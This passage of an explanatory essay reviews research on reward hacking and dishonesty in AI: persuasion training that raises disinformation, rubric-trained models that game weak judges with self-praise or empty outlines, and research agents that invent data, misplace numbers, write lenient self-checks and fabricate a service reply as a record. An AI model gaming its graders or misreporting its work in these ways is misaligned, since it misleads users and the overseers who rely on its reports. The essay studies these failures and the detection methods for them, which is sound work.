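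In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for simulated audiences. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

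Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was one model's social media disinformation, which fell. In the most striking case, the share of the other model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while its posts won 57.5% of contests against those of the untrained model. When El and Zou described the simulated audience only by traits such as age and income, disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average, though misrepresentation in sales pitches did.

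Real people chose one trained model's sales pitches over the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, what the model learned from an automatic judge also worked on people. The share of this model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so lies can't explain most of the gain in persuasiveness, and the added falsehoods were largely a by-product.

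The largest study of people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In one experiment, a reward model trained on earlier conversations selected the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. For the openly available models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

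Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence persuaded people most. With that instruction, a version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. An automatic fact-checker with web access rated the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

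Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but less accurate when they made a lot of them. Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people, since a model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. It did seem to persuade the Old Bailey juror, perhaps because the juror needed a particular piece of proof that the record did not contain, whereas a model arguing about politics can usually find another true point to make.

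People are nonetheless poor at penalising false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than human persuaders, including champion debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The AI systems' effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but a reward measured straight after the conversation would not reflect that decline.

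### Telling the model to be accurate

If people cannot filter out falsehoods, instructing the model to be truthful might keep falsehoods out of its arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory with Americans who had each chosen one they were unsure about. When it was allowed to invent evidence, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the experimenters instead required accurate and truthful arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points and the decrease stayed about the same, at 11.0.

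The Old Bailey prosecutor was also told to be honest, but it ended up inventing evidence in nearly every game. The crucial difference is probably that GPT-4o was not being trained on these conversations, so nothing rewarded it for ignoring the instruction. Even without such training, models vary in how willingly they mislead. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied.

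Part of the drop with GPT-4o came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it kept 64% of its original effect, partly by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. Checking each fact would miss this, and the Old Bailey audit would miss much of it too. The audit did not count it as distortion when a prosecutor left out evidence that favoured the defendant or drew an aggressive conclusion from a real item of evidence. A prosecutor could therefore persuade the juror to convict an innocent person without using any forbidden tactics.

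Corrections were more effective. After the conversations in which GPT-4o had been free to invent evidence, a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one, and belief in the theory fell to 3.2 points below where it had started. The correcting model had the full transcript and the original instructions, which showed that the first conversation was meant to mislead. Someone reading a persuasive answer in ordinary use would not have that information.

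## Rubric-graded training in medicine and science

Questions such as how to relieve a sore neck or why the pH of water depends on temperature have many good answers, so a program can't grade a reply by comparing it with an answer key. A language model could give each reply a single grade from 1 to 10, but that grade would depend on the model's overall impression. A rubric leaves less room for impressions because it gives the model specific things to look for.

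Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than models trained on a single grade. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Rubrics also made judges of every size better at picking the better of two answers, and the smallest judges improved most. This is useful because training involves grading a huge number of answers, and smaller judges use less compute.

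But the judge must still decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and someone must choose the criteria. A model can learn to exploit mistakes in either.

### From a checklist to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn a rubric into a reward as follows:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight of all criteria

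Their rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of RubricHub's rubric for the question about water. The rubric gives 10 points for saying both that temperature affects the pH of pure water and that this pH is not always 7. It gives 9 points for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be given with its temperature.

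Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics with only positive weights, though a few criteria rewarded responses for avoiding a fault, such as making medically incorrect statements.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

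The training judge's score is the proxy reward, and the panel's score is the reference. Both scores use the same answers, rubrics and formula, so any gap between them must come from the judges' verdicts. With the weak judge, the proxy reward in medicine rose throughout training, but the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway and then fell to 0.36.

The experimenters defined an *exploitation rate* to measure how much of the new reward was undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

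Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 10, 6, 5 and 4. All three panel members reject the criteria worth 10 and 5, two of them reject the one worth 6, and all accept the one worth 4. The exploitation rate is (10 + 5) / 25, or 60%. The criterion worth 6 does not count as wrong because one panel member accepted it, so the measure tends to understate exploitation.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger models trained on the medical questions with the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

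The rate is a share, so it can rise because undeserved credits increase or because genuine improvements become rarer. The reference score levelled off, which suggests that the second happened at least in part. Even with the weak judge, the model ended with better rubric scores than it started with. Its HealthBench score, graded by another model, rose from 21% to 29% by step 200 and ended at 28%, compared with 32% with the strong judge. The experimenters had the resources for only one run per setting, so they don't know how much these figures would vary across repeated runs.

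### How the judges went wrong

The experimenters collected 53,447 undeserved credits and had a language model describe and sort the mistakes. They fell into three groups of similar size, which the question about water can illustrate:

- **Accepting part of a requirement (36.0%).** An answer says that pH changes with temperature but leaves out that it is not always 7, and the judge credits the whole criterion.
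- **Treating something unstated as stated (34.6%).** An answer says that warm water forms more ions, and the judge infers that the process absorbs heat.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** An answer discusses ions and temperature in general, and the judge credits it with the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but both made the different kinds in almost the same proportions, which barely changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer of these mistakes without eliminating any one kind. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which judges give high marks for information that is missing from the answer. Combining explicit checks for this information with adjustments to the rubrics improved results on medical tasks.

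### Answers that vouch for themselves

A judge may also give higher scores for a feature that no criterion mentions. Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, deliberately added biases of this kind. They trained a small model on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately so they could see when training began to increase the bonus instead of improving the answers.

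The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On medical questions, it began doing so around step 68 for blessings but only around step 460 for self-praise. Early in training, blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, but self-praise was more common in bad ones, so the rubric score at first discouraged self-praise. Despite this delay, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

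The experiments in *OPD Before RL* produced self-praise without a planted bonus. A small model first learned to imitate answers from a larger one, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. The small model then trained on rubric rewards for science questions. In one case, it was asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its states. It wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The answer contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks.

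By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. The experimenters had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, but told it to ignore claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion. A program then checked the quotations. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, so the judge could recognise most of the empty claims when told to look for them.

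The model probably learned this behaviour while imitating the larger one. In a second version, the small model wrote its own answers during the first stage and was trained on which next words the larger model favoured at each point. After the same training on rubric rewards, only 1.7% of this version's answers were flagged by the search, and regrading lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

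Removing the instruction to maximise the score from the imitation version did not solve the problem, because the model learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. Regrading with a stricter judge lowered the average score in this run from 0.677 to 0.362. The experimenters used regrading to measure the problem, not to train the model, so it's unclear whether a model could learn to fool the stricter judge too.

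### More complete, but worse

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

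| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

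*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric that shows how this can happen. The question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of the 16 criteria requires a section called "Upper Age Limit", another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a third requires two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice each. Two criteria ask for a brief, focused answer, but a long answer can fail both and make up the points on other criteria.

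The model also has to answer without seeing the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the rubric to the untrained medical model, the panel scored its answers at 0.75, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric. So the untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when it was given them. When the criteria are hidden, including more material is a sensible way to gain points.

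The drop in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. The rating scale counted mistakes, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer would tend to score lower even if the same share of its claims were wrong. Answers that met more of the presence criteria for a given question tended to contain more wrong claims, but not a larger share of them. A patient who acts on one of those wrong claims is still worse off. The overall decline was larger after training with the weak judge, at 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating of the medical model trained with the strong judge fell by only 0.24.

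*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up rubric points. When points are summed, a reminder to drink water can make up for a missing instruction to call an ambulance. The paper tested this with two HealthBench scores. *Coverage* is the share of points earned on detailed criteria like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria from doctors, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

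The experimenters first edited the untrained model's answers to see which changes would raise the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several versions of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
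| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In an all-or-nothing group, the model earns credit only if its answer meets every criterion. An answer that misses the decisive one of three equally weighted criteria would earn two thirds of the points if they were added separately, but it earns none when the criteria are grouped this way. Under a failure clause, a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care, cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains.

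Changing how the points combine recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, whereas limiting length recovered almost none. Adding up the points is therefore part of the problem, but appropriateness stayed well below its starting level under every version of the reward. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward. Training the model to imitate a set of good answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, but lowered its scores on medical and science exam questions by about 5 points.

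### Knowing when to stop

The panel is too expensive for many developers to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They gave the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

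Suppose the model gives its rubric-guided answers an average log-probability per token of −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, a gap of −0.5. If training raises the first figure to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2 because the model has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

The gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through, near the point where the panel's score peaked, but the weak judge's score did not indicate a need to stop. Across three sizes of medical model, stopping when the gap was smallest left the panel score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the weak judge's highest score.

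However, the method's target is answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking even though the panel, which judged without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers.

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs and compares early answers with later ones. Its best version detected the exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, without access to the separate bonus scores, and its estimate of when the exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. Each run had a single planted bias, which made the task easier than finding the mixed biases of a real judge.

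### Making the reward harder to exploit

Yang and colleagues tried a method called Rubric Dropout, which removes a random share of the rubric's criteria at every training step before calculating the reward. It grades all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A tidy summary written only to satisfy a "well-organized" criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage.

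GPT-4o-mini graded the models during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them on questions outside the training set. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Removing 60% made the medical model worse, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

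Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. The peaks were similar, particularly in medicine, so a developer who knew when to stop could get much of the same benefit by ending training early.

Repetition within a rubric weakens the method. If three criteria cover the same point and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a unit. For the largest models, this added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

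*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training penalises false statements directly, unlike the training described above. Its predecessor learned mainly from rubrics, and once it met the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details to gain a few more points, which raised the risk of false claims. For the new model, the developers added a fact checker that splits each answer into separate claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each one. Reusing earlier verdicts for matching claims cut searches by about 85%, but the system sometimes matches claims that give different doses.

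A penalty on the share of false claims also encourages padding. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, the model can halve the error rate by adding ten obvious truths. The developers therefore weighted the penalty and tied it to the rubric reward. Baichuan-M3 made fewer false claims than GPT-5.2 in their tests, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

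### The panel's own mistakes

Most of these results depend on a stronger model being closer to the truth than a weaker one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, similar to the agreement between human graders in other studies. The strong training judge scored about 80, matching the panel on this test, while the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

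The panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they may share mistakes that a unanimous vote would not expose. The experts also judged answers from GPT-4 models, not from models trained to satisfy a judge, and such training can produce errors that a judge is unusually likely to miss. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in their stronger judge could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rises, but a bias that grows as the model's style changes could do so.

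Ratings made without a rubric may also be unreliable. The panel's instructions were to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which favoured the original model's style. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different companies compared answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in science one preferred the trained model in nearly 99% of comparisons and the other preferred the untrained model in 90%.

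## Research papers written and reviewed by AI

A doctor can judge a medical answer from general medical knowledge, but reviewers of a research paper did not see the experiments it describes. They usually trust that the authors ran those experiments and copied the numbers correctly. AI systems can now run experiments, write papers about them and review the papers.

### From an idea to a scored manuscript

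The best-known AI system for writing and reviewing research papers is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced in 2024. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it on the task of reducing the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. The user supplies a research goal, working code for a basic experiment and a few example ideas. A language model (GPT-4o in this test) proposes more ideas and searches the literature by keyword to decide which are new. It then edits the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results in a standard template. Finally, a language model reviews the paper.

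Each paper cost between $6 and $15 and took about 3.5 hours of human work. According to the summary in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five of the 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment that was meant to save energy used more computing resources, and the paper reported a gain in accuracy instead. The system also labelled micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as a new idea, and it left placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here" in its manuscripts. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, and warned that a reviewer who only skimmed them might not be able to tell them from human work.

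An attentive reader would catch many of these faults, and newer models make fewer of them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, for faults that do not show in the finished paper. Both run many variants of an experiment and use an internal reward to choose which one to write up.

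Researchers in machine learning normally fit a method on training data, choose between variants on validation data, and use the test data only once, for the final result. To check whether the systems followed this practice, the experimenters took five variants that ranked in the same order on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the variant with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Both systems favoured variants with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor, whereas a system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same variant.

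Suppose a system tries 20 methods on a test set of 1,000 questions, and each method has a true accuracy of 70%. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.4 points, so if the methods make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. A paper that includes only that method will report a gain of nearly 3 points that does not exist, even though the system did measure the score.

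At this step, the system selects for acceptance rather than validity by picking the result that will look best in the paper. The AI Scientist runs on ready-made language models and, unlike RLHF, does not use its scores to retrain them. But picking the best-scoring of many attempts still works like the first round of selection in the lenient judge example.

A method can also look better than it is because of the tests chosen for it. Luo and colleagues asked the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory to pick four of 20 datasets. When the AI Scientist could see the best earlier score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory was merely careless, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. Both systems sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller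 or invented dataset without saying so in the paper. However, neither looked at the test data while training its methods, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately reported only favourable measures.

### Tasks that nobody could finish honestly

Real research often fails because data are missing or a tool does not work, and an honest researcher then has to say so. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 tasks in which admitting failure is the only correct response. Seven models each attempted every task, for a total of 231 runs, and the experimenters graded each run's report and records against checklists they had written in advance.

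The experimenters found misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). Another 43 runs had unsound methods but no misconduct, so 34.2% of runs had some problem. These figures do not estimate how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary research, because every task was designed as a trap. The experiment also had only three tasks of each type, and the experimenters did not measure how well the graders agreed.

The models followed familiar rules of data science, and none tuned its method on the test data or hid unfavourable measures. They did much worse when something essential was missing. In one task, the data file contained nine column headings but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

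The original instructions had put the models under pressure to finish. They forbade a model to stop, ask for clarification or give up because of missing data before it had written its report. The experimenters therefore repeated the three missing-data tasks with and without those instructions, with three runs per model and task:

| Missing-data tasks | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
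| Runs in which the model invented data | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Runs in which it invented data and did not disclose it | 20.6% | 3.2% |

Removing the pressure made the models much more open about inventing data, but they invented it about as often. Yang and colleagues write that all seven models made up data, but their run-by-run results for this test show none for GPT-5.2. The other six invented data in two of the three tasks whenever they were pressured. Yang and colleagues blame training that rewards continuing over stopping. This is plausible, since a judge comparing finished reports has little reason to reward one without results, but they did not train any models to test it.

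Disclosure is also of limited help, because models often mentioned a problem in a limitations section but left their tables and recommendations unchanged. Sometimes they noticed a flaw and carried on. In one task, a retailer set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so strong sales led to more advertising as well as the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted this problem in a code comment, then used a method that ignored it and claimed a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Similarly, the Old Bailey prosecutors learned to recognise invented evidence but still used it.

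Agents will also argue for plainly false claims. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and instructed them to carry out a study and write a paper supporting each one. A language model rated the papers on how professional they looked, how closely they kept to the claim and how persuasive they were. The resistance score was 100 minus the average of these ratings, and the best agent scored only 27.4. The agents almost never refused, and their average time per paper ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes.

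The experimenters had asked for supporting papers, so this measures how well the systems followed instructions more than how often they made errors. Even good formatting lowered a system's resistance score. The differences between subject areas are more informative. The papers scored 86 to 87 out of 100 for preserving claims about physics, engineering and earth science, but only 74 to 75 for claims about mathematics and mysticism. The experimenters suggest that a model can check a mathematical claim by calculation, whereas a physical claim can be presented with formulas and experimental language and still be hard to refute.

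### Real numbers in the wrong place

More recent agents, given real research problems, make subtler mistakes. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 unpublished follow-ups that ten scientists had proposed to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The scientists also set out what a good paper would have to achieve. Each agent attempted all 15 follow-ups, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. GPT-6 Astra then judged the 135 papers together with their code and logs.

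Of these papers, 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents passed it on none. No paper met the scientists' full standard. The grading was strict, since one failed item failed the whole paper. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the individual integrity items. Some papers fell short of the scientists' standard without being dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method had missed the target and wrote the paper anyway.

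The most common integrity problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, in 90 papers. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Careless self-checking contributed to this. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had finished its experiments, but copied the list of experiments from its launch script instead of its original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient self-checks in 58 of the 64 runs they examined closely.

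The judge was the same model as the most successful agent, so it may have favoured its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5. This judge also put OpenAI's agents far ahead, but it passed 12 papers, compared with the original judge's 6. The ranking of the developers therefore looks more reliable than the number of papers that pass, which depends heavily on the judge.

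To check whether the unsupported numbers were invented, the researchers also took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that did not report a result. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result the paper described, 47 were real values that belonged to something else, and 6 had no source in the files. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values that belonged to something else.

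In one paper, the accuracy reported for the agent's new method was that of the older method it was compared with. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. A third reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only matching figure in the files was the 1.57 seconds that one step had taken. Even the six numbers without a source may not have been made up, since an agent could have calculated them without saving the result.

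Searching an agent's files for every number in its paper catches invented numbers, but it missed between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the sample because most of them appeared somewhere in the files.

### A correct result with a false explanation

An agent can also report its numbers accurately but be wrong about what causes them. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents whether a light detector buried in ice could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the arrival times of the light they produce. The agents could run a physics simulation at different distances from the detector. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 models, the agent reached a correct result but gave an explanation that its own data contradicted.

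In three of the Claude runs, the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They based this on how much of the light arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event, which at 10 metres was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But in the same data, 37% of the light from muons arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with only 17% for electrons, so muons had the sharper burst.

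The measure was misleading because electron events contained about eight times as many photons (particles of light). With so many photons, a few were likely to arrive very late. These late photons made the event last longer, so most of the others fell within its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the two particles produced similar numbers of photons, the difference disappeared. A reviewer who checked only the result at 10 metres would have found it correct, but anyone who relied on the explanation would have expected the method to work at longer distances too.

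An agent that was honest about one claim could still be careless about the next. In five other runs, Eulig included a false hint about the physics, and all five agents rejected it after looking at their data. But one of them then justified its preferred measure by claiming that muon light had an intrinsic spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

Eulig proposes testing each explanation by using it to predict the result in a setting that the agent did not use to support it, then running the simulation there. This exposed four of the seven false explanations. He found the other three only by recalculating the results with a measure already known to work, which would not be available for a real discovery. He alone classified the runs, and he designed both checks afterward. The experiment shows that the failure occurs, but it is too small to estimate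 how often.

### Checking the code and logs

Studies cited by Liu and colleagues have found that automated reviewers often recommend accepting fabricated papers. These reviewers can also undervalue good ideas. Language models give more weight to technical soundness and less to novelty than human experts do. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not.

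Even a better reviewer would lack the evidence it needs if it saw only the paper. In the example of the 20 methods, the paper describes only one of the 20 recorded in the logs. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking a language model whether papers produced by AI systems had hidden faults such as selective reporting. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the code and logs too, it was right 74% of the time. Liu and colleagues cite a later version of the study in which the figures were 53.7% and 81.5%. The papers came from a dataset built for the test, so accuracy might differ on ordinary submissions.

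Access to the files also makes it possible to trace individual numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that finds every place where a number occurs in the agent's files and compares the labels there with the words around the number in the paper. It repeats the comparison with slightly different numbers to check that the match is not a coincidence. The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers in their sample, and 78 of those were correct. Most of the numbers it could not certify were also correct, so a failure to certify is a reason to look more closely rather than evidence of an error.

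A language model that saw the same evidence accepted nearly all the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else. The two methods worked well together. In the part of the sample that the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 numbers passed both methods, and 51 of them were correct.

The program certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the original judge had rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly. The judge had checked only two or three items about numbers per paper, mostly headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 may report headline results carefully and other numbers less carefully, but they would need a larger hand-checked sample to confirm this.

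Many developers do not publish enough for such checks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. Records can also be false if the agent writes them itself. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Qwen3.5 could not access an online service its task required, so it made up the service's reply, including a realistic message number and usage statistics, and saved it as a file. Records are stronger evidence when separate software writes them and the agent cannot edit them.

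### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Careful checking takes time, and the number of papers is growing. Yang and colleagues mention that a system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours at an average cost of $1,040 each. ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, received 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews. Reviewers overloaded with cheap papers may take shortcuts, which would make such papers more likely to be accepted.

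Liu and colleagues describe this loop with a mathematical game. Authors either write mainly for acceptance or do exploratory research, which is riskier and more expensive. Reviewers either rely on surface signs of quality or check the work carefully. Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that rely on surface signs. Then

author's gain from writing for acceptance = α + βy

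reviewer's gain from relying on surface signs = γ + κx

Here α is what an author gains by writing for acceptance when every review is careful, and β measures how much that gain grows as superficial reviewing spreads. Similarly, γ is what a reviewer gains from a shortcut when every author does exploratory research, and κ measures how much acceptance-oriented papers add to that gain by increasing the workload. People gradually switch to whichever choice pays better:

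dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

dy/dt = ρ · y(1 − y)(γ + κx)

The number ρ sets how fast reviewers adapt compared with authors.

Suppose α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5. The values of α and β could arise if acceptance is worth 1 and exploratory research takes extra effort worth 0.1. Careful reviewers accept exploratory papers 30 percentage points more often than papers written for acceptance, and superficial reviewers accept them 20 points less often. With only careful reviewers, writing for acceptance saves 0.1 but loses 0.3, so α is −0.2. With only superficial reviewers, it gains 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is 0.5 more than with only careful reviewers, so β is 0.5.

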